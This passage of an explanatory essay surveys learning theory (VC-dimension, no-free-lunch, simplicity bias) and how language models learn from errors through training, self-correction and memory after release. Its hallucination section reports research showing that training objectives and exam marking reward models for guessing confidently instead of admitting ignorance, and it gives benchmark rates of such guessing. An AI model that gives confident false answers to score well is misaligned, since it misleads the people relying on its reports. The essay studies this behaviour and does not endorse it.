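A perceptron's weights can take infinitely many values, so the bound for finite lists of rules does not apply to it. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already dealt with this problem in 1971. They asked how many cases a class of rules can label in every possible way, rather than how many rules it contains. The largest such number of cases is now called the class's VC-dimension, after their initials.

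One class of rules divides a flat surface with a straight line. Three points that are not in a row can be labelled + or − in eight ways, and for each labelling some line separates the + points from the − points. No four points allow this. If they are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC-dimension of this class is therefore three. A class of rules has a guarantee that holds for every possible source if and only if its VC-dimension is finite, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee.

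This resembles Popper's preference for theories that run a greater risk of refutation. No data can refute a class of rules that can fit any labels. In 1934 Popper defined a theory's "dimension" as the largest number of observations that can never refute it, whatever they are. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compared this definition with Vapnik's and found that they give different numbers. Popper's dimension depends on the smallest number of observations that can refute the theory, while Vapnik's is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every way. For example, three points in a row labelled +, −, + refute the claim that a straight line separates the classes, so the claim's Popper dimension is two.

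Popper also tended to equate a simple theory with one that has few adjustable numbers, and he described sine waves as simple. But the class of sine waves whose only adjustable number is frequency has infinite VC-dimension, because a high enough frequency can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points, while some classes with a great many adjustable numbers have a low VC-dimension.

Corfield and colleagues consider that Popper may simply have made a mistake, but they also offer a more charitable reading. Vapnik's theory concerns how well a learner that takes whatever examples arrive will do on more of the same, whereas Popper's scientist looks for examples that would refute a theory. Suppose the theory is that a flat boundary separates women from men by weight, height and waist size. The scientist has found a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. The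 scientist then looks for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm, who would refute the theory because the three people would lie on a straight line with the man in the middle. Seldin and Schölkopf, in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*, likewise suggest that falsification is active and most statistical learning is passive.

The distinction matters for what counts as learning from mistakes, because a passive learner can have an excellent guarantee and still never discover its errors on cases that its source rarely produces. But Popper never explained why anyone should rely on a well-tested theory's next prediction, as people do when astronomers announce an eclipse. Learning theory gives a figure for how reliable a prediction is, provided that the source stays the same.

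### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s the mathematician David Wolpert proved results that seemed to undo all this. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with an example about bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Each kind is tasty or not. Suppose someone has tasted five kinds and has to predict whether the other three are tasty.

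There are eight ways the three untasted kinds could turn out, and all of them are consistent with the five tastings. If the learner predicts that all three are tasty, its score depends on which of the eight is true:

| Correct predictions | Number of ways this can happen |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

That makes 12 correct predictions over the eight possibilities, an average of 1.5 out of three. Any other set of predictions produces the same table, however the learner arrived at them and whether it expected untasted bowls to be like the tasted ones or the opposite. Wolpert concluded in 1996 that, on average, all learning algorithms are equivalent. One of his targets was cross-validation, a standard technique in which researchers set some examples aside and choose whichever method does best on them. By his reasoning, they would be equally justified in choosing the method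 that does worst.

The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee derived above. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about oatmeal. If the learner considers all of them, with five examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error rate is (5.5 + 3.0)/5, or about 170%, which guarantees nothing. If the learner considers only the eight rules that depend on at most one feature, 51 random bowls bring the bound down to 10%. But if the truth depends on two features, those eight rules may all fail to fit. The guarantee is useful only after somebody has excluded most of the possible rules, and Wolpert's result shows that the tastings alone can't do this.

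### Replies to Wolpert

The most common reply is that the average already assumes that past cases are no guide to new ones. It gives equal weight to every way of completing the pattern, so each new bowl is as likely to be tasty as not, whatever the earlier bowls were like. Someone who had tasted a million kinds and liked them all would still have to give the next a probability of one half of being tasty. Learning is impossible in such a world by definition, as R. Bharat Rao and colleagues observed in 1995, so it is unsurprising that no method beats guessing there.

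Wolpert replied that other weightings are possible, but for each one that favours a given method, another favours its rival, so anyone who uses a method needs a reason to think that the real world suits it. He didn't deny that some methods work better in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he shifted the burden of proof, because he gave no good reason for equal weights either, or for thinking that there is any fact about how probable each possible world is. They are right, but a weaker result holds without any averaging. For every method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. Putnam's diagonal argument proves a result of this kind for sequences.

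Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that most standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a class of rules that somebody thinks suitable for the problem. Such an algorithm can't reasonably be expected to succeed whatever the world is like, but it can be expected to come close to the best rule in whichever class it receives. Proofs in learning theory show that many algorithms do this. Cross-validation has a justification of this kind, unlike its reverse.

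This draws on a criticism of Hume that Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Everyone has a mother, but it doesn't follow that somebody is the mother of everyone. Similarly, every induction needs some assumption, but there may be no single assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that all inductions need. A doctor assumes one thing about infections and a brewer another about yeast, and each can give reasons. Those reasons rest on further inductions, so the demand for justification never ends. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. They justify the algorithm and leave the choice of model to be defended case by case.

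A critic of machine learning may object that the person who supplies the model has then done the important part, as Popper complained about the builders of an induction machine. This objection has some force when an engineer picks eight rules about oatmeal because of what cooks have told her, but much less when the class of rules is so wide that it excludes almost nothing, as in the networks discussed below.

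The philosopher Gerhard Schurz answers Hume and Wolpert without assuming anything about the source. His proposal, meta-induction, applies induction to methods of prediction. Before each event, the meta-inductivist collects the forecasts of every available method, gives more weight to methods with better records and predicts the weighted average. The forecasts are numbers between 0 and 1, and the error is the distance between the forecast and what happens. With *n* methods and *T* events, suitable weights keep the meta-inductivist's average error within

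√(ln *n* / 2*T*)

of the best method's. For ten methods and 1,000 events, that is about 0.034. The theorem holds for any series of events, even one that an enemy has arranged to cause as many errors as possible.

Schurz then argues that, because methods that project past patterns have so far done better than fortune-telling, a meta-inductivist should now favour them. He thinks this avoids Hume's circle, because a mathematical proof supports the policy of trusting methods with good records, and experience is needed only to show which methods have them. He also objects to Wolpert's average, arguing that anyone who gives equal weight to all sequences is already certain that the world is irregular.

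The proof has limits. If every available method fails, so does the meta-inductivist. The bound also concerns the average over all *T* events, so a method with an excellent record can still get the next event wrong. And past records fit green and grue equally well, so a meta-inductivist who starts from equal weights gives equal weight to green and blue. As with Vapnik's classes of rules, the result depends heavily on which methods were in the initial pool. Still, Schurz has a good answer to anyone who asks why they should take track records seriously at all.

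### Networks that can fit anything

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues challenged learning theory in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cars, frogs and ships, and replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a frog might be labelled "ship". They then trained standard image networks on these photographs without adjusting any settings. The networks learned the random labels perfectly but were wrong on 90% of new photographs, the same error rate as guessing.

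The second result is no surprise, since there was nothing to learn. The first is awkward for the theory because the same networks, trained on the true labels, do well on new photographs. A network that can fit any labels on its training set is like the list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, so according to the theory its fit is no evidence that it will generalize. When Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual devices for restraining a network, such as a penalty on large weights, the networks did only slightly worse on new photographs, as Sterkenburg and colleagues recount.

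In 2019 the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described the pattern more fully. As they enlarged a class of rules, errors on new cases first fell and then rose, as textbook theory predicts. Once the class was big enough to fit the training data perfectly, enlarging it further made the errors fall again, sometimes below their earlier minimum.

None of this refutes the theorems. They show when a learner is guaranteed to do well whatever the source, and a learner without that guarantee may still do well on the sources it meets. But something other than the theorems must then explain its success. Training must somehow arrive at one of the few rules that work on new photographs, out of the countless rules that fit the training photographs.

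### A built-in preference for simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for the reason in a problem small enough to analyse. The network had to answer 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven 0s and 1s. A function here is a list of 128 answers, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its list. By this measure, a list of 128 zeros is very simple because it shortens to almost nothing, while a list of coin tosses is complex because it hardly shortens at all.

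They began with untrained ten-layer networks, setting the weights at random 100 million times and recording which function the network computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

Next they trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of training answers. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test, which is a small example of Wolpert's average. The trained networks did far better than chance when the target function was simple, but badly when it was very complex.

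To test whether the preference for simple functions was responsible, the team weakened it, which they could do in one type of network by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The altered networks still learned all 64 training answers, but they made many more errors on the test when the target was simple. They kept some preference for simplicity, as the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function. But each extra unit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so the probability of each function has to halve to stop complex functions from becoming likelier as a group. The probability did halve in the ordinary networks, but it fell more slowly in the altered ones, so they were more likely to produce a complex function than a simple one.

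This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the preference and observed the effect, but wider starting weights may also change other things about training. Mingard and colleagues saw the same decline on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, where they could not calculate the probabilities of whole functions and so argued from the resemblance to the small problem. They also expect other preferences that arise during training to matter a lot in large language models.

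Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations of this kind rely too heavily on the word "simple". Vapnik's theory has a theorem connecting the size of a class of rules to its reliability, but they know of no comparable theorem connecting the simplicity of a single rule to its reliability. Whether a rule counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it, as the grue example shows.

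A small change to the earlier derivation shows what is missing. Before seeing any data, give each rule *f* a share *P*(*f*), with all the shares adding up to 1, and allow the rule a chance δ*P*(*f*) of slipping through when it is bad. The same steps then show that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all *m* examples has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/*P*(*f*)) + ln(1/δ))/*m*

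If a network settles on a function with a share of 2⁻²⁰ after 1,000 examples, the bound is about 1.7%. So a preference among rules can yield a guarantee even if the class of rules is vast. But the proof works for any shares, including those that favour the most convoluted rules. The bound is low only if a rule with a large share happens to fit the examples, which depends on the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about more elaborate bounds of the same type.

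Mingard and colleagues would not disagree, since they say structured data are half of the explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider, without endorsing, three answers to why real data suit the networks' preference: the world is simple, scientists collect and sort their data in ways that bring out simple patterns, or the preference suits some subjects and not others. The first answer is close to Hume's Uniformity Principle, with "simple" in place of "uniform".

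Simplicity can also mislead. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is probably a shortcut, and proposes that learners should distrust such solutions. A shortcut, such as the rule "snow means wolf", works on the training data and on test data from the same source but fails elsewhere.

### Larson on induction and explanation

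In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that systems limited to induction can never reach general intelligence. People also reason by abduction, which means guessing at an explanation. Someone who sees a letter dated 3/4 arrive in early March may guess that the sender is American. The guess doesn't follow logically from the letter, and the person can make it without having seen any earlier letters from that sender. Larson held that abduction is not a form of induction, that nobody knows how to program it, and that more data won't supply it. Quillette's *The Case Against the Case Against AI* repeats his description of machine learning systems as "sophisticated counting machines" and adds the story of Russell's turkey, which is fed every day and expects to be fed again, until it is killed at Christmas.

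Habaraduwa (2024) makes a similar case in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*. Astronomers expect the Sun to die in billions of years, although nobody has seen it fail to rise, because they have a theory of how stars work. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted an orbit to 22 observations of the asteroid Ceres and predicted where it would reappear. Habaraduwa contrasts this curve-fitting with Kepler's laws, which he regards as an explanation. But the equation Gauss fitted came from Kepler's laws, so the example shows how well induction can work when a theory supplies the class of rules.

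Larson is right that the guarantees stop where the source changes, and the turkey's last morning does not come from the same source as the others. The turkey fails partly because it has only its own mornings to go on. A person in its position does better by knowing about farmers and Christmas. But most people learned about those from what others told them, and a language model's training text contains plenty about both, including explanations as well as events.

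Even if nobody can program abduction, a machine might still learn it. Valiant studied the acquisition of skills that nobody can program explicitly, and nobody has written down a procedure for recognising tables either. Larson needs the stronger claim that training on examples can't produce a system that forms explanations. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reject the usual argument for this claim, that a system trained only to predict the next word must be repeating memorised patterns. A simple objective does not limit training to simple ways of meeting it. One might add that natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, yet it produced people who can form explanations, such as Kepler.

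The experimental results are mixed. In one kind of test, the model must predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do, which means inferring a cause that nobody can observe. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski in which an assistant wrote forty such stories from scratch, so that the model could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But a year earlier Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to a story could make its predecessor, GPT-3.5, fail. When a bag with a misleading label was transparent, the model still predicted that the person would believe the label. A later study found that such models often got the answer right once the story stated that a person can see into a transparent bag. Their failures therefore look more like gaps in knowledge than an inability to reason about hidden causes.

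The 2022 Quillette essay goes further than the turkey example and denies that any amount of data or speed will let a machine conceive an authentically new science. Since then, as Keller and Eisenmann report, language models have performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students whose problems nobody solves by counting earlier solutions. A defender of Larson can reply that a contest problem is not a new science, and that a computer can check a proof line by line, so a system can make thousands of bad guesses and easily discard them. An explanation of why a patient is ill or a bridge fell down can't be checked this way, so whoever proposes it has to look for the case that would refute it.

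## How language models learn from errors, 2022–2026

An error can improve a language model's later answers only if something identifies it as an error and the model's weights or the text in its context change as a result. Since 2022, chatbot developers have relied on five ways to make such changes in response to errors.

| Route | What changes | How long the change lasts | Who or what decides that an output was wrong |
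|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text | The weights | Until later training alters them | The next word of the text |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | The weights | Until later training alters them | A checker that the developers chose, such as an answer key or a program that tests code |
| Correction in a conversation | The context | Until the conversation ends | The user, an error message or the model itself |
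| Notes kept between sessions | A stored file that enters later contexts | Until somebody edits or deletes it | The same, but only if the lesson gets written down |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, in a new version of the model | Until the next version | The developers, who choose what data to add |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, writes one step of learning as

(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

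Here θ is the weights, *s* is what the system stores outside them (such as notes), *e* is the new experience, and *U* is the procedure that combines them. Turing similarly separated a machine's complete rules from its changing store, which here is divided into θ and *s*. The employee's objection on Monday changed neither θ nor *s*, so its effect ended with the conversation.

Notes are the easiest of these changes to inspect. *Forage V2* (2026) describes a system in which agents write documents about what they learned from their failures. People can read and criticise these documents, and a different model can use them. Lessons stored in a model's weights are much harder to read or to transfer to another model.

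Retraining is the slowest way to correct a language model. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain that developers freeze a model's weights before release because further training on new data usually has too large or too small an effect. The most common way to add a lot of new data was to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars. A correction might reach the weights months later, if the developers included it at all.

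### One correction, step by step

Suppose that a model in training has to choose between two continuations of a sentence and gives the right one a probability *p* of 0.2. The penalty, or loss, is −ln 0.2, which is about 1.61. The model computes *p* from a number called a logit, which for a two-way choice is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), here −1.39. Raising the logit lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − *p*, so the training procedure raises it by 1 − *p* times a step size. With a step size of 1, three corrections look like this:

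| | Logit | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Next change to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.39 | 0.20 | 1.61 | +0.80 |
| After one correction | −0.59 | 0.36 | 1.03 | +0.64 |
| After two | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.67 | +0.49 |
| After three | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.46 | +0.37 |

The corrections shrink as the answer improves, but they don't stop when the right answer becomes the likelier one. Unlike a perceptron, which changes its weights only after a mistake, this procedure uses only the size of the loss and doesn't classify answers as right or wrong. It also can't adjust one logit in isolation, because it slightly changes a huge number of weights, and those changes can improve or worsen the model's predictions for other sentences.

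In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model writes its own answer and a checker scores it. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and training makes an answer more likely in proportion to its score. If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.2, the model produces it on only one attempt in five, so the average change to the logit is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 instead of 0.8. If the model never produces the right answer, it learns nothing. Developers therefore usually train on text first, which gives the model some chance of success. More elaborate versions compare several attempts and also make the failed ones less likely.

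The advantage is that the model can generate its own examples. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) describes AlphaProof, which learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then produced a hundred million more while interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A machine trained this way learns from its own mistakes in a plain sense, because it makes the failed attempts itself and the checker judges them without a person's help.

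A checker determines which attempts succeeded, but someone still has to choose which successes to train on. In *From Acting to Learning*, Yan, Jie and colleagues (2026) used nine methods to select successful interactions and trained 288 copies of a small language agent on them. In one comparison, agents trained on interactions selected by their expected effect on the weights succeeded on 81% of test tasks, about eight percentage points more than agents trained on randomly selected interactions.

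Many rewards come from human raters, and Silver and Sutton object that raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert can approve a recipe that produces a terrible cake. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, for example through a report from someone who ate the cake. People still choose which consequences count, as Samuel chose the aim of his checkers program. But a grounded reward can show that the raters were wrong, so the people who choose what to measure no longer have to know the right answer.

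### Falsehoods that training rewards

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Training on text can favour guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose that the training text contains many biographies, each of which gives a birthday, and that the model has no information about the next person. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is ln 365, or 5.90, whichever date the text gives. If it instead puts half of its probability on "I don't know", which biographies hardly ever say, and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, the loss rises to ln 730, or 6.59. Yet a model that picks one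 of the 365 dates at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Any language model can be used to judge whether statements are true, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that a model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when judging an even mixture of true statements and random falsehoods. The result requires the model's probabilities to be reasonably accurate on average, which training on text encourages. No model can identify the right birthday for somebody whose birthday was not in its training text, because birthdays follow no pattern. So a model that fits its training text well should still produce false birthdays.

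Their estimate of how many errors a model will make uses Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from training on it should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model that is 20% sure should guess, since a guess is worth 0.2 points on average. They propose giving a confidence level *t* with each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the average score only if the chance of being right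 exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same guess is worth 0.2 − (0.8 × 9) = −7 points on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which may create a similar incentive.

Some theorists think that no model can avoid hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that no computable model can agree with the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know". Such a program would be of little use but would never hallucinate. In 1947, Turing had already described this choice between wrong answers and no answers.

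In 2026 the leading models differed greatly in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the firm Artificial Analysis. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the test measures the share it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. In Artificial Analysis' updated version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate was 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

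Claude Fable 5.2 guessed far more readily. It answered the most questions correctly, 79%, and its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% wrongly, more than half of those it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate of guessing, at 8%. Knowing more and guessing less are therefore separate improvements, and both have raised net scores since November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The updated test is also harder, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

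A made-up birthday can thus succeed by the training objective, be a sensible guess under an exam's marking scheme and fail by the standard of truth. Kalai and colleagues want to reduce such answers by changing the marking scheme, which fits the view that people supply the standard. But a model may already contain some of the information it needs to meet the standard of truth. The *System Hallucination Scale* paper cites evidence from 2022 that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers are right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

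### Correcting an answer without outside help

A model that can estimate whether it is right might also find its own mistakes. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues tested this by asking language models to review and revise their reasoning without outside feedback. As *The Calibration Floor* (2026) recounts, the answers tended to get worse. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues note in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) that some of the gains reported in earlier experiments depended on access to the correct answers. If an experimenter asks for a revision only when the answer is wrong, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

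The arithmetic is unforgiving. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it breaks a right one. Review helps only if

(1 − *a*)*f* > *ab*

A model that is right half the time gains from reviewing its work only if *f* is larger than *b*, while one that is right 90% of the time gains only if *f* is more than nine times *b*. This is one reason a better model may gain less from such review.

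In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu uses a puzzle from researchers at DeepMind to suggest another obstacle. One of two boxes contains a sweet and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the sweet, so a model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the sweet. When the model has to choose, it treats its own choice as if it were the expert's and predicts a sweet with certainty, although its chance is one half. Similarly, a model that writes a false sentence may treat it as evidence when writing the next one.

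Esanu compares this to Wittgenstein's private language, in which whatever seems right is right. The comparison fits a model that reads only its own output. It fits less well once a user objects or code fails to run, because the model then receives text that its output did not determine.

Researchers have since trained models to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists two such methods from 2025. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning over successive attempts at a problem, and S²R rewards the checking and correcting steps as well as the final result. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch errors on the way. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, went through the word letter by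 letter and correctly answered 1.

Results from 2026 show that self-correction now works well on some problems. Stav and colleagues asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. On logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, this removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Gains were much smaller where checking was difficult. On one set of hard multiple-choice problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, ending slightly worse. In the word game Codenames, where a clue is seldom simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

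Other researchers are more sceptical of such gains. *The Calibration Floor* tested models with up to 12 billion weights and found that most of their apparent self-correction came from changes in format. The second answer was often no better than the first, but the grading program could read only the second. Format can't be the main explanation for the gains on the logic puzzles if the models were finding assignments that failed and replacing them with ones that worked, but the result is a good reason to examine the revised answers themselves.

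*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. Stronger models avoid the easy errors in the first place, so their remaining errors are harder to detect, and the difference doesn't mean that weaker models are better at correcting. The same paper found that a model's explanation of its error can fail to match its accuracy and confidence in other sessions. A model's apology is therefore poor evidence that it has learned anything.

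In 2024, Gladys Tyen and colleagues distinguished the skill of finding an error from the skill of fixing one. Popper's ideal scientist needs both skills and must also devise the test that exposes the error. Current models come closest to this ideal when they can easily check an answer by substituting values into a formula or running code.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network may become unable to learn from its errors even when the feedback is perfect. Researchers had known since 1989 that training a network on new material can erase what it learned before. Dohare and colleagues studied a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new.

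Researchers paired categories from a large collection of labelled photographs to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. A neural network trained on each pair and was then tested on new photographs of the same two things. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. It got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse.

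In another experiment, a simulated ant-shaped robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Even when nothing in its surroundings changed, it improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time. Many units in the networks had almost stopped responding to anything, and the weights had kept growing under the standard method. Training starts with small random weights, which give the network a variety of units to build on, and long training uses up that variety.

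Dohare and colleagues' remedy gives new random weights to a tiny proportion of the least-used units at each step. With this change, the networks kept learning throughout the experiments. Samuel's checkers program had similarly replaced its least useful features. A penalty on large weights also helped, while several standard training techniques made the problem worse.

These experiments show that loss of plasticity is not inherent in neural networks. They do not show how severe it is in large language models, which the team could not study systematically because a single training run costs millions of dollars. Eliminating loss of plasticity would not prevent forgetting. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reports that language models keep earlier abilities if developers mix old tasks into the new training, and lose them without this rehearsal. In one method,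 the model itself writes the examples for rehearsal.

### Sutton's argument that language models don't learn from experience

Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, is a founder of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award for it. He thinks that language models have a more basic fault than forgetting or loss of plasticity. He put the case most directly in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument runs roughly as follows:

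1. To keep learning in ordinary life, a learner needs some way to tell, in ordinary life, whether it did the right thing.
2. An agent that seeks reward has one, because the right action is the one that brings reward. So does an agent that predicts events, because it can wait and see what happens.
3. A language model learns from examples of what people wrote. After its release, nobody supplies the words that it ought to have written.
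4. So a language model has no goal and no standard against which to check itself, and in Sutton's words, "There's no right thing to say."

Patel replied that when a model predicts the next word, the actual text can show the prediction to be wrong. Sutton answered that the next word is the model's own action. He said that to learn from experience, the model would have to predict how the world will respond to that action, and change when the prediction is wrong. Patel also pointed out that models trained by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but distinguished working out the consequences of assumptions from learning how the physical world behaves.

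The third step fairly describes training on text, but it leaves out much of what developers now do afterwards. When a model writes code, runs it and receives a reward only if it works, the result of running the code determines whether it was right. Silver and Sutton themselves say that models increasingly learn to program this way. Sutton can still object that this learning happens before release. He is right that, in an ordinary conversation about dates, a released model has no built-in check on whether the letter went out with the correct date.

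His claim that surprise changes nothing is true of frozen weights but not of behaviour. A model that reads an error message usually tries something else. Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning as adapting behaviour through trial and error, and they explicitly allow the adaptation to happen in context, without any change to the weights. By that definition, the models that improved over ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers were learning from experience. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, by contrast, holds that a frozen model with a temporary context is not a continual learner, though it may be part of one if something outside it preserves the lessons. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* likewise argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not.

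Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation must first imitate its elders. Sutton agreed but regarded imitation as a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. Even if he is right, imitating elders first doesn't stop a hunter from learning by experience later, so starting with imitation need not stop a machine from doing the same.

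Sutton has a better argument for continued learning, which he and Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. As *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) explains, they hold that the world is too large for any limited learner to model completely, so the learner has to keep track of the part it is in instead of memorising the whole. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives this a mathematical form, in which an agent that is part of the world is always limited relative to it, however large the agent grows. The guarantees of learning theory do not hold in this setting, because they assume that new cases come from the same source as old ones. For example, a model that has learned every date convention in its training text can still misread a company's dates if the company changed its convention last week.

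Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of it learns continually, and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. In principle, such a network could protect the weights that hold established knowledge while changing others quickly. In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents of this kind. OaK is so far a research programme, and nobody has shown that it matches language models on the tasks they do well.

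### Learning after release

Most systems that learn after release keep the weights frozen and store their experience as text. To find out whether the experience helps, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice on the same series of problems, once with its earlier experience and once from a fresh start every time. They define gain as

(score with experience − score from a fresh start) / (highest possible score − score from a fresh start)

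A system that scores 0.4 out of 1 from a fresh start and 0.5 with experience has a gain of about 17%, because it improved by 0.1 out of a possible 0.6. Calculating gain this way avoids crediting a strong model for what it could already do.

In one of the six kinds of task used by Asawa and colleagues, an agent has to answer 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. An agent that remembers what the names mean needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

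The highest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. When the same model had to keep its own notes instead, it gained 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate memory system, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run. Notes can omit a detail that later matters, or keep a conclusion after the evidence for it has gone. But these models were older than those that later improved at Earthborne Rangers, and none of the systems tested could change its weights.

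*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, used longer assignments based on 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The agents' weights were frozen, but they could keep notes and reusable procedures. Claude Code, running Opus 5, did best. It passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 combinations of model and software, telling the agent what was wrong and letting it revise once raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

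That is a modest gain from a correction, but an agent that fails the first level never attempts the other four, so the total understates what it could have done on them. The scores also combine learning with existing ability. An agent might pass the third level because it remembered a lesson from the second, or because it would have passed anyway, and only a comparison with an agent starting fresh on that level could show which.

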